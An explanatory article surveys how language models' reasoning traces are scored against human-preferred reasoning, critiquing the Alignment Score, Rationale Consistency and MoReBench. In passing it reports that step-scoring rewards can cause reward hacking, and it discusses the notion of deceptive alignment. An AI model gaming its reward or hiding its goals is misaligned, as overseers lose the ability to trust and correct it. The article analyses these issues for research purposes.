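# Diagnosing and Training Reasoning Alignment in Language Models

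## What it means for a model's reasoning to match human preferences

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and people can judge that reasoning separately from the answer. Reasoning alignment is the degree to which the written reasoning matches the reasoning that people prefer, or would give themselves. It is different from accuracy. Suppose someone asks two models whether 91 is prime, and both correctly say no. One explains that 91 is 7 times 13. The other explains that 91 is not prime because its digits add up to 10, which is not prime. The second model's rule is wrong, since the digits of 19 also add up to 10 and 19 is prime, but anyone who marks only the answers will give both models full marks.

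### The basic terms

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends evaluating traces because an observer can inspect and check them, while computation inside the network stays hidden. But a trace may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Researchers often call a trace "faithful" when it does, though *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) notes that the word more commonly means consistent with the question and with the trace's own earlier steps. Reasoning alignment concerns the text, so a model could in principle score perfectly on it with traces that had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

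In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over outputs. Given a question, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training shifts those probabilities based on scores given to the outputs. A reward model takes a question and an output and returns such a score, usually a single number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) uses "reward model" more broadly to include fixed rules and other untrained sources of reward.

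A judge model is a language model that scores or compares texts according to written instructions. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a judge to give each reasoning trace separate grades from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. Judges and reward models partly overlap. A generative reward model writes out its reasons before it picks the better of two responses, so it also produces a reasoning trace, which can be as unsound as any other.

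An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on the final answer. A process reward depends on the reasoning trace, whether it scores the steps one at a time or the trace as a whole. In the case of 91, an outcome reward treats the two models alike, and a process reward can tell them apart. (Usage varies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, count any score for a complete response as an outcome reward and keep the word "process" for scores on single steps.)

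### Three standards for human-preferred reasoning

"Human-preferred reasoning" can mean that the steps are correct, that the reasons are ones people would give, or that people find the trace coherent and readable.

In mathematics, most people would think of correctness as the standard for reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier divide it into groundedness, meaning that a step is true to the information in the question, and validity, meaning that the step contains no error of inference or calculation. Suppose a trace gives 1965 as the year Einstein died. The step is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955. It is invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

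A faulty step can still lead to the right answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the fraction 16/64. Striking out both sixes leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the same method fails for almost any other fraction.

How often models combine faulty reasoning with a correct answer depends on whether one measures it as a share of faulty traces or of correct answers. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks each step of a trace against a supplied text, 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) classes the reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers as flawed, depending on which of three models wrote them. Those models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and "flawed" meant a score below 0.8 on the paper's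 own scale, so a different cut-off would change the percentages.

Larger models do better but still have this problem. Mang and colleagues tested two leading 2025 models from OpenAI on 32 mathematics problems, and found right answers with unsound solutions in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. They had chosen the problems because a weaker model's correct answers to them all had unsound solutions, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems.

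Many judgments can't be proved, so for these it makes more sense to ask whether a model gives the reasons that people would give. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example similar to the case of 91. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini each compared two sets of advertisements for a product named Tips, where the request had set a 100-character limit. Both models preferred the same set as the human expert. The expert's judgment rested on four points, including that the losing set never named the product and exceeded the limit. o3 made three of these points, while o3-mini made none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emoji and the clear labels, and credited the winning set for stating that its ads were under 100 characters, without checking their length.

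The winning set did carry that label, so o3-mini's remark was accurate, but the label wasn't why the expert preferred the set. This standard also has a weakness, because people's reasons can be incomplete or bad, and a model gets no credit for noticing something the experts missed.

Form is the loosest of the standards. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, compare models' traces with human-preferred ones, meaning coherent and readable traces with correct final answers. Coherence in this sense depends partly on what a reader needs to see. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a trace containing the step "Next, we add 42 to 16" when no earlier step has explained where 42 came from. The step may be valid, if a reader can work out the 42 from the question, but it is still incoherent. They also concede that such judgments are subjective. One group of annotators marked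 the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, and another marked it as unnecessary.

Readers do have consistent preferences in some settings. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants found DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning traces harder to interpret than summaries or after-the-fact explanations of them. They gave the highest ratings to algorithmically generated, verifiably correct traces, so a trace can be both correct and readable.

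A reasoning trace can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a trace could use Fermat's little theorem to show that 91 is not prime. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 on division by 91, but it leaves 64. Every step is correct, but this isn't the reason people would give, since nearly anyone who knew the answer would just say "7 times 13". The digit-sum trace is short, orderly and easy to follow, but its logic is invalid. A high score on one standard is therefore weak evidence about the others. Lee and Hockenmaier likewise note that an evaluator tuned for one criterion may not work for another.

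### How a reward changes a model

A score does nothing to a model until a training algorithm turns it into a change in the policy. A common choice for reasoning models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy writes a group of outputs (64 of them in that paper), and each output receives a reward. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output:

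advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With outcome rewards, every token in an output receives that output's advantage. The update raises the tokens' probabilities if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative. To prevent abrupt changes to the policy, training limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

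GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its estimate of how much reward to expect. The older algorithm PPO needed a second network for this, about as large as the policy. The resulting advantage is purely comparative, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it as the value of an output relative to other outputs for the same question.

Suppose the policy writes four outputs about 91, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

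| Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 is 7 × 13 | not prime | 1 | +1 |
| 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91 | prime | 0 | −1 |
| 91 is an odd number | prime | 0 | −1 |
| The digits add up to 10, which is not prime | not prime | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 away from it. The standard deviation is therefore also 0.5 (taking the average over all four outputs), and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

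The tokens that state the digit rule receive the same advantage as the tokens that state the factorization. The digit rule is a bad step, but the update reinforces it because the output's final answer was right. In the output that tried 2, 3 and 5, every statement about those divisors is true, but the update makes all of them less likely because the conclusion was wrong.

Now let the reward require sound reasoning as well as a right answer. The digit-sum output drops to 0, the rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages come to about +1.73 for the factorization and −0.58 for each of the others. This is what a process reward is for. The same arithmetic has an unwelcome side, however. If the digit-sum output were the only one in its group with the right answer, an outcome reward would give it the +1.73. On hard questions, where right answers are rare, a lucky shortcut gets a bigger push than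 it would on easy ones. (When all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, none of them differs from the mean and the question teaches the policy nothing.)

Such accidents seem likely to cancel out, since the digit rule will eventually be applied to 19 and lose there what it gained on 91. That narrows the worry to shortcuts that reliably end in the right answer, and memory is plausibly one. Mang and colleagues studied Miracle Steps, in which a muddled derivation suddenly arrives at the correct expression. They had a 4-billion-parameter model answer without showing any working and examined its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems where the model's solutions had contained Miracle Steps, against 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. Sixty-four guesses is generous, and they claim only that memorization from earlier training is a likely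 contributor. Still, an outcome reward gives a model no incentive to derive an answer it can recall.

### History

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process supervision of language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using grade-school problems. The two approaches led to similar rates of wrong answers. Among solutions with right answers, however, at least 12.4% contained a mistake when reinforcement learning had used final answers alone, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. Both figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder problems and collected about 800,000 human labels on single steps. A reward model trained on those labels picked out a correct solution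 for 78.2% of 500 test problems and outperformed a reward model trained on outcomes.

Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the policy. The case for process rewards has become less clear when they are used to train the policy. Liu and colleagues report that outcome rewards can do better in that setting, and that models that score steps may lead to severe reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that outcome rewards can also improve a model's ability to check individual steps, even though the model is rewarded only for predicting whether a solution is correct.

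### Diagnostics and corrections

A diagnostic is a trace measurement used only to learn about the model. A correction is any use of a measurement that changes what the system outputs, whether by selecting among several samples, repairing a trace or training the model.

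## Comparing a model's reasoning with a reference chain

One way to diagnose a model's reasoning is to compare its trace with a reference chain, a trace that people have selected as correct and well structured. The comparison can cover the content of the steps or how they relate to one another.

*ROSCOE* (2022), an early suite of trace metrics by Golovneva and colleagues, compares content. Some of its scores need only the question, such as faithfulness, which averages how well the steps align with the question's sentences. Others need a reference chain, such as reasoning alignment, which measures the overlap between the trace and the reference. For each step, the hallucination score multiplies 1 minus the step's alignment with the question by 1 minus its alignment with the reference. A step that aligns 0.3 with the question and 0.9 with the reference gets 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, while a step that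 aligns 0.3 with both gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The trace's score is 1 minus the largest product, or 0.51 if these are its only steps. A step that draws on outside knowledge can therefore still get a low product if the reference draws on the same knowledge.

Comparing content with a reference requires a reference chain for every question, and it penalizes sound arguments that take another route. If the reference gives the factors of 91, a correct trace that uses Fermat's little theorem and the digit-sum trace will both overlap little with it, so the low overlap won't show which of the two is wrong.

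Wang and colleagues presented the Alignment Score in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. The score measures whether the steps within the model's chain relate to each other in the same pattern as the steps within the reference chain. It does not directly compare steps across the two chains.

### How the Alignment Score works

Each model's prompt contains a worked example (a multiple-choice question, its answer and a reference chain), followed by a new question. The model is instructed to solve the new question in the same style and in exactly the same number of steps. Each step is one short sentence, and a conclusion follows the last step. The number of "hops" is the number of steps before the conclusion.

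So the reference chain answers a different question from the one given to the model. In the paper's example, the reference chain is about thunder and lightning, and the new question is why ice floats on water. In a stronger model's chain, which scores 82, water takes on an open structure as it freezes, so the ice is less dense than the liquid and floats. A weaker model's chain scores 67. It goes from the premises that ice is frozen water and that ice and liquid water are different things to the conclusion that ice floats, leaving out the step about density.

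The prompt also tells the model to output only the chain and the answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 work through a problem at length before they reply, so for them the scored text is the short chain the prompt asks for, not the long trace before it.

An entailment model then reads the statements of each chain in pairs. This is a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It gives three probabilities: that the first statement entails the second (p_E), that it contradicts it (p_C), and that it does neither (p_N). The entropy of the pair is

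H = −(p_E log₂ p_E + p_C log₂ p_C + p_N log₂ p_N)

Entropy measures the entailment model's uncertainty. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one label, and about 1.58 when it splits the probability equally among the three labels.

A chain with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A two-hop chain has three statements (two steps and a conclusion), so it has three pairs. Wang and colleagues arrange the entropies in a matrix and use only the part above the diagonal, which counts each pair once. Dividing each entropy by the chain's total gives shares that add up to 1. p_ref denotes the reference's shares and p the model's.

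The final step measures how far apart the two sets of shares are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With m as the midpoint between p_ref and p,

D = ½ Σ p_ref log(p_ref / m) + ½ Σ p log(p / m)

Alignment Score = (1 − D) × 100

Identical shares give a D of 0 and a score of 100. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithms, but base 2 fits the stated score range of 0 to 100, because D then can't exceed 1.

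Here is an invented two-hop example.

| | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 1 and conclusion | Step 2 and conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference entropy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Model entropy | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reference share | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Model share | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Midpoint | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Both sets of entropies happen to add up to 2. The first sum in the formula is about 0.053 and the second is about 0.041. D is their average, 0.047, which gives a score of 95.3. The model's share for the first pair is three times the reference's, so a score in the nineties doesn't require a close match.

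The choice of divergence matters a good deal. *Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. It rejected the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it tends to smooth over "subtle but critical mismatches", but the published version adopted it because it is bounded and more stable. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 31 on three-hop chains in the first version and 79 in the published one. The questions and references also changed, so the divergence doesn't account for the whole increase, but a score of 79 is meaningful only within its own set-up.

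### What the calculation leaves out

Entropy measures how concentrated the entailment model's probabilities are, but not which label is most probable. If the model assigns 98% to entailment and 1% to each of the other two labels, the entropy is about 0.16 bits. The entropy is the same if the model assigns 98% to contradiction and 1% to each of the others. A chain whose statements clearly follow from one another can therefore have the same entropies as a chain whose statements clearly contradict one another.

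Wang and colleagues partly guarded against this in their first version by counting "logical disconnections", cases where the entailment model classified the last step as contradicting the conclusion. The published version has no such count.

Normalization then removes the overall level of uncertainty, so only the proportions affect the score. Halving the model's entropies in the example above, to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, changes neither its shares nor its score.

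The comparison also leaves out what the steps claim. It has to, because the reference is about something else, and this omission lets one reference serve many questions. But it also means the formula doesn't check whether a step is true. Even the digit-sum trace would score 100 against a reference whose entropies had the same proportions.

One of the paper's cases shows the problem on a real question about which animals will compete best for resources after a grassland fire. Two chains share their first three steps, the third being that animals living underground can avoid the fire's immediate effects, and both conclude that underground animals will do best. The lower-scoring chain's fourth step is that these animals can reach resources the fire has affected less, while the higher-scoring chain instead has a remark about ground-nesting animals losing their nests. A judge model reasonably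 preferred the lower-scoring chain, because its fourth step is the one that connects living underground to competing for resources. Wang and colleagues present this as a failure case, and one would expect such failures from a measure with no access to content.

The paper describes the score as reflecting "structural and logical, rather than surface-level, agreement". "Structural" seems fair, but "logical" is harder to defend because the measure can't distinguish entailment from contradiction.

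The score might still be informative. The prompt asks each model to imitate an example, and imitating the structure of an argument on a new subject takes some skill, so a model that can do it may well reason better. On that reading, the score partly measures imitation, which fits the paper's description of higher values as showing "stronger style imitation" along with better coherence. A natural control would be to score each chain against a reference the model had never seen, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

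### Scores for eight models

Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 1,024 multiple-choice questions, half from ScienceQA and half from ARC-Challenge, two sets of mostly scientific questions. They used reference chains of one to four hops, with 256 at each depth.

| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 75.2 | 79.4 | 73.4 | 70.4 | 76.0 |
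| LLaMA2-13B | 77.5 | 79.7 | 77.2 | 72.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.9 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.6 | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.8 | 80.1 |
| o1 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 82.9 | 84.0 |

The averages roughly follow the models' general ability. They correlate at 0.88 with results on MATH (competition mathematics), 0.83 with GPQA (graduate-level science) and 0.87 with MMLU (knowledge across many subjects). Wang and colleagues conclude that the score can reliably indicate overall reasoning quality.

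Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.88 runs from roughly 0.46 to 0.98, and the calculation assumes independent data points, which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are not. The three benchmarks are also not three separate confirmations. MATH and MMLU have a correlation of 0.94 with each other across these eight models, so anything that correlates with one is likely to correlate with the other.

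On three-hop questions, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning scored slightly higher than GPT-4o's, although it answered 76% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 93%. Falcon-7B answered only 23% correctly, slightly worse than guessing among four options, but its reasoning still averaged 73.4, about five points from GPT-4o's average. Scores for a single model typically had a standard deviation of 10 to 14 points on these questions, so a single chain's score is weak evidence of which model wrote it.

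Wang and colleagues later added three newer models, apparently in the same three-hop set-up. Qwen3-4B averaged 78.4, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 both averaged 78.6, all just below GPT-4o's 78.8. The published correlations don't include these models. If the score tracked reasoning ability closely, one would expect GPT-5 to score clearly higher than a model with 4 billion parameters.

### The peak at two hops

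Seven of the eight models scored highest at two hops, and GPT-4o-mini scored highest at one. Wang and colleagues attribute the two-hop peak to a trade-off. A one-hop chain has only one pair of statements, which is too little structure to reveal good reasoning. Longer chains have more structure but also more room for error, and one bad step affects every pair it belongs to.

The first half of this explanation conflicts with the formula. A one-hop chain has only one entropy, so that entropy's share of the total is 1. The same is true of the reference, so D is 0 and every one-hop chain should score exactly 100. The published averages, however, are between 75 and 82. Wang and colleagues call the one-hop score a "trivial lower-bound regime", but the formula as printed makes it an upper bound.

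The appendices give no separate rule for one-hop chains. Perhaps the software normalizes entropies differently, but then the printed formula may not be the one used for the scores at two, three and four hops either. The first version had the same discrepancy. Its one-hop averages ranged from 46 to 58, but its formula for normalized divergence would also have produced 100.

This matters for the headline correlations because the published averages are the mean of the one-, two- and three-hop scores, without the four-hop scores. A third of each average therefore comes from the depth at which the formula and the numbers disagree. Averaging the two-, three- and four-hop scores instead lowers the correlations to about 0.81 for MATH and 0.74 for both GPQA and MMLU. These are still fairly strong, but the intervals around them are wide because there are only eight models.

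The decline after two hops could occur without extra errors, because shares must add up to 1, which leaves a chain with few pairs less room to differ from its reference. If entropies varied at random by the same amount at every depth, the average divergence would be roughly proportional to 1 − 1/(number of pairs), which is 0.67 at two hops, 0.83 at three and 0.90 at four. A model that averaged 80 at two hops would then average about 75 at three and 73 at four, even if its steps fit together equally well at each depth. Most of the published declines are about that size or smaller.

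These scores are weak evidence that models reason less coherently over longer chains, though that may well be true. Wang and colleagues concede that they have no theoretical explanation for the decline.

### Thematic shift and redundant reasoning

A single score doesn't show what went wrong in a chain, so Wang and colleagues also count two types of error. Both counts use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the sentences have similar meanings and lower when they don't.

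A thematic shift is a pair of consecutive steps with a similarity below 0.563. Counting these shifts in a chain is meant to catch reasoning that goes off topic.

A reasoning step is redundant if its similarity to any earlier step is above 0.816. One chain in the paper, about why a branch floats, has the step "Because it is less dense, it will float on water" followed by "If an object is less dense than water, it will float." The second step is worded differently but adds nothing the argument still needs.

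Wang and colleagues set the thresholds using 256 four-hop chains written by LLaMA2-13B. Two consecutive steps count as a thematic shift if their similarity is below the 10th percentile, and a step counts as redundant if its highest similarity to an earlier step is above the 75th percentile. About a tenth of the consecutive pairs in those chains therefore count as shifts, and about a quarter of the steps after the first count as redundant. The counts show whether a chain shifts theme or repeats itself more than LLaMA2-13B's chains do, but not whether it does so too much.

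They report that both errors become more common as chains get longer, and regard them as the main cause of lower scores at greater depth. This is plausible, but a longer chain also offers more opportunities for both errors. For example, the fifth step could resemble any of four earlier steps, while the second could resemble only the first.

A thematic shift is also probably not always an error. In the first version, which used a fixed threshold of 0.5, Wang and colleagues found a thematic shift rate of 72% for GPT-4 on three-hop chains and 2% for GPT-Neo, a much weaker model with 2.7 billion parameters. GPT-Neo had a redundancy rate of about 20%, against 3% for GPT-4. A model that repeats itself will seldom change the subject, and a good argument often has to bring in a new fact. For example, the factorization of 91 is unrelated to its being odd, but a trace that moved from one to the other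 would be making progress.

That version also fitted the Alignment Score to the rates of these two errors and two others, logical disconnection and "causal reversal", in which the conclusion entails the last step. The fit accounted for 87% of the variation in the penalty. Redundancy had the largest coefficient, at 1.50, followed by thematic shift at 0.76, while logical disconnection had 0.23. Since the score can't distinguish a contradiction from an entailment, a small coefficient for contradictions is about what one would expect, and it doesn't show that they do little harm to reasoning.

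### Whose preferences the score reflects

Language models wrote the reference chains that Wang and colleagues use, and a language model did most of the selecting. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe the chains as human-preferred and say in the main text that they filtered them manually. In the first version of the paper, they called the chains human-written.

According to the published appendix, a strong model such as GPT-4o wrote several candidate chains for each question. Wang and colleagues discarded those with wrong answers, and a judge model rated the rest for readability, logical coherence and whether each step made a single, non-trivial move. The chain with the best combined rating became the reference, unless it failed a simple rule-based check, such as one for duplicated steps. Wang and colleagues inspected a random 5% of the results, which would be about 50 chains out of 1,024.

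The latest preprint gives a different account. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate more than 15,000 candidates. They removed wrong answers, used a judge model to cut the pool to about 2,000, and then checked chains themselves in small batches until they had 1,024. They describe this as a sanity check "rather than collecting human preference labels". They also write that the models that generated the candidates differ from the ones they tested, although GPT-5 appears on both lists.

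The two accounts agree on the main point. In the checklist that accompanies the paper, Wang and colleagues confirm that they recruited no outside annotators and that their own checking was the only human involvement in annotation. They could reject references, and according to the published account they checked a small sample.

A test with human readers could have made up for this, but Wang and colleagues again used a judge model to check whether higher scores match human preferences. They chose it "to avoid human subjectivity and potential bias". For each question, the judge compared a chain from ordinary majority voting over several samples with the chain that had the highest Alignment Score among those that gave the majority answer.

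The judge tended to rate the chain with the higher Alignment Score higher. In one version of the test, it rated that chain as more coherent in 28.5% of comparisons and less coherent in 12.0%, with the rest tied. The figures for readability were 45.5% and 22.5%. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with three judge models and three entailment models, and the higher-scoring chains had better average ratings in all nine combinations. The gains were small, 0.06 to 0.23 points out of 10 for coherence and 0.21 to 0.27 for readability.

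The consistency across nine combinations is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one judge or one entailment model, but much weaker evidence that people would judge the chains the same way. A judge model had already selected the reference chains for readability and coherence, so the test may largely show that judge models favor chains built like the ones a judge model selected.

The judges may not have been blind, either. The prompt randomizes the order of the two chains, but it has a slot for the name of the method that produced each one, and in the published examples the judge's explanations refer to the paper's method, SC-Align, by name. If the judge saw the name, that alone could have biased its ratings, and a small bias would be enough to produce an effect of a tenth of a point.

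Wang and colleagues call the score "a diagnostic indicator" and warn that a high value does not guarantee truth, accuracy or safety. They acknowledge that the choice of references may favour some styles of reasoning over equally valid ones, and that the judge may have its own stylistic biases. They have tested the score only on multiple-choice questions with one correct option. A trace written in ordinary paragraphs would have to be divided into steps before scoring, and one that branches or backtracks would need a new way of matching its structure to the reference.

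## Checking whether a model gives the reasons that people give

The Alignment Score doesn't depend on the claims in a trace's steps. A more direct approach is to ask people for their reasons and count how many of those reasons a model also gives. This is most useful for judgments that nobody can prove right or wrong, such as which of two answers is better or what someone should do in a moral dilemma.

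### Rationale Consistency

Rationale Consistency applies this idea to judge models and generative reward models, whose task is to predict which of two responses people will prefer. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduced the measure at the same conference where the Alignment Score was presented. Both papers are by a Wang and colleagues, but the groups are different, and most of the Rationale Consistency group work on Alibaba's Qwen team. Their paper also uses Rationale Consistency as a training reward, but its evaluation of existing models is purely diagnostic.

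The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two responses to a request and explain their preference. Wang and colleagues took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and engineering, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the explanations into "atomic" reasons, each covering one specific point, then merged duplicates and dropped remarks like "Response 1 is better than Response 2". Every comparison in the final set has between three and seven reasons, averaging 4.4. Wang and colleagues inspected 93 of the lists and found them faithful to the original explanations.

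The model being evaluated sees the request and the two responses. It lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A judge model then scores how well the model's reasons match the human ones, from 0 (absent, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (the same point with the same key evidence). If s_ij is the score for human reason i and model reason j, the total for one comparison is

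S = max over π of Σ s_ij, summing over the pairs (i, j) in π

where π is any way of pairing the reasons that uses each human reason and each model reason at most once. With n_k human reasons in comparison k, and N comparisons in all,

Rationale Consistency = (1/N) Σ S_k / n_k

The pairing has to be one to one. Otherwise, a model could pack several complaints into one sentence and get credit for matching several human reasons.

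The published prompt doesn't fully implement this. It requests the best match for each human reason but doesn't require the judge to use each model reason only once. Software could remove the duplicates afterwards, but it would have no second-best matches to replace them with.

The limit of five reasons also caps some scores. If the experts gave seven reasons, a model can recover at most five of them, or 71%. The cap is the same for all the models, so it affects their scores more than their ranking.

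### The advertising example

The comparison of ads for Tips, in which o3 and o3-mini both agreed with the expert's verdict, shows how the score works.

| Expert's reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The losing set never names Tips | 1 | 0 |
| The losing set uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | 0 | 0 |
| The losing set exceeds 100 characters | 1 | 0 |
| The winning set leaves out the idea of playing "in advance" | 1 | 0 |
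| Rationale Consistency | 3/4 = 75% | 0/4 = 0% |

The last reason is a criticism of the winner. GPT-5 had instructions to keep only problems and errors, so the list excludes the experts' praise. o3-mini's remark about the emoji would have received no credit even if the expert had liked the emoji too.

The reason about length also depends on how the request is read. The user wrote "count limit 100", which the expert took to mean characters, including those in hashtags. On that reading, three of the four losing ads are too long. Without the hashtags, all four are under 100 characters, and none is close to 100 words. o3 gets credit for reading an ambiguous request as the expert did, and a model that had reasonably assumed the user meant words would have lost that credit.

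None of this justifies o3-mini's reasoning, which never checked the length. But the example shows that the score measures agreement with particular people, which isn't quite the same as sound judgment.

### Results for 19 models

Wang and colleagues evaluated 19 models, and even the best recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Models with similar verdict accuracy often had very different Rationale Consistency scores. For example, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro.

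The scores hardly depend on which of two judge models does the matching. Wang and colleagues used a Qwen3 model for the main evaluation and DeepSeek-R1 as a check, and the two sets of scores had an R² of 0.983. This agreement supports the ranking, but they don't report comparing either judge's matches with a person's.

The more convincing check uses a new subject and different annotators, who gave reasons for their preferences between pieces of creative writing. The ranking of models was similar to the one on HelpSteer3, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings. Some models changed position, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose to first place.

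Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually means that a model behaves well during training to protect goals its developers don't want it to have. The evaluation doesn't show that o3-mini had such goals or intended to deceive anyone. It reached the expert's verdict but gave reasons the expert hadn't given. As with any trace, those reasons may not have produced the verdict.

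The 40% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the reasons another expert would recover. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that current models can't reliably replace human annotators, but they give no human score for comparison.

One of their examples suggests that the human score could be well below 100%. A user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him, and three annotators compare two replies. Their combined list has three criticisms of the first reply:

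- It suggests without evidence that Geoffrey Howe, one of Thatcher's ministers, may have said she "mesmerized" him.
- It doesn't directly refute the claim about hypnosis.
- It digresses into the difference between metaphors and literal claims.

Judging by the comments printed in the paper, one annotator made only the first criticism and another made the first and third, so they would have scored 33% and 67% against a list they had helped to write. This is a single example, and the printed comments may be incomplete. But a list that pools several people's reasons will usually contain more than any one of them would mention, so 40% may be closer to human performance than it seems.

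### MoReBench

Moral dilemmas are a harder case for this approach, because thoughtful people can reach opposite conclusions. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas that scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. An AI advises a person in 59% of the dilemmas and must decide what to do itself in the rest.

Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the benchmark's rubrics, which have 20 to 49 criteria per dilemma and 23,018 in total. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition notices early signs of altitude sickness in Alex, the team's most reliable climber. Turning back would protect Alex but lose the season's only chance to collect important data. Among other things, a good response should consider that Alex's symptoms could signal danger for the others, note that turning back puts grant funding at risk, and reach a clear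 conclusion.

The experts weight each criterion from +1 (slightly important) to +3 (critically important). Criteria that describe something a response should avoid have weights from −1 to −3. In the Himalayan rubric, recommending that the team leave Alex behind has a weight of −3.

A judge model, GPT-oss-120b, reads the trace and decides whether it fulfils each criterion. As Chiu and colleagues describe the score, a trace gets 100 if it fulfils every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. This amounts to

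score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria fulfilled + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

with every weight counted as positive. (The equation printed in the paper runs from −1 to 1 and, read literally, rewards a trace for fulfilling negative criteria, so it probably contains a mistake.)

The weights in the Himalayan rubric add up to 51. A trace that recommended leaving Alex behind but was otherwise perfect would score 48/51, or 94. If it instead omitted only the grant funding, which has a weight of 2, it would score 96. The instructions reserve −3 for errors that make a response actively harmful, deeply unethical or completely invalid, yet such an error lowers the score by only about two points more than this omission does. The score mainly measures how much of the rubric a trace covers.

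The judge is reasonably accurate but far from perfect. Chiu and colleagues compared its decisions with human experts' on 7,176 pairs of responses and criteria. The judge's F1 score, which penalizes both missed criteria and false credit, was 76 out of 100 in its worst category. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much to run.

Chiu and colleagues scored the traces of 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. This table shows the share of criteria the traces satisfied in each of the rubrics' five dimensions.

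| Dimension | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Clear process | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Logical process | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helpful outcome | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

(The text of the paper gives lower averages for some dimensions, including 41.5% for logical process, but the figures for individual models average to the ones above.)

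Chiu and colleagues conclude that models are good at avoiding harmful advice but poor at logically integrating moral considerations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an empty trace can often satisfy a harmlessness criterion. For example, an empty trace would satisfy both harmlessness criteria in the Himalayan rubric, because they describe things to avoid.

Larger models didn't generally do better. In several model families the smallest model had the highest overall score, and scores barely correlated with results on popular benchmarks for mathematics, code and general reasoning. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion.

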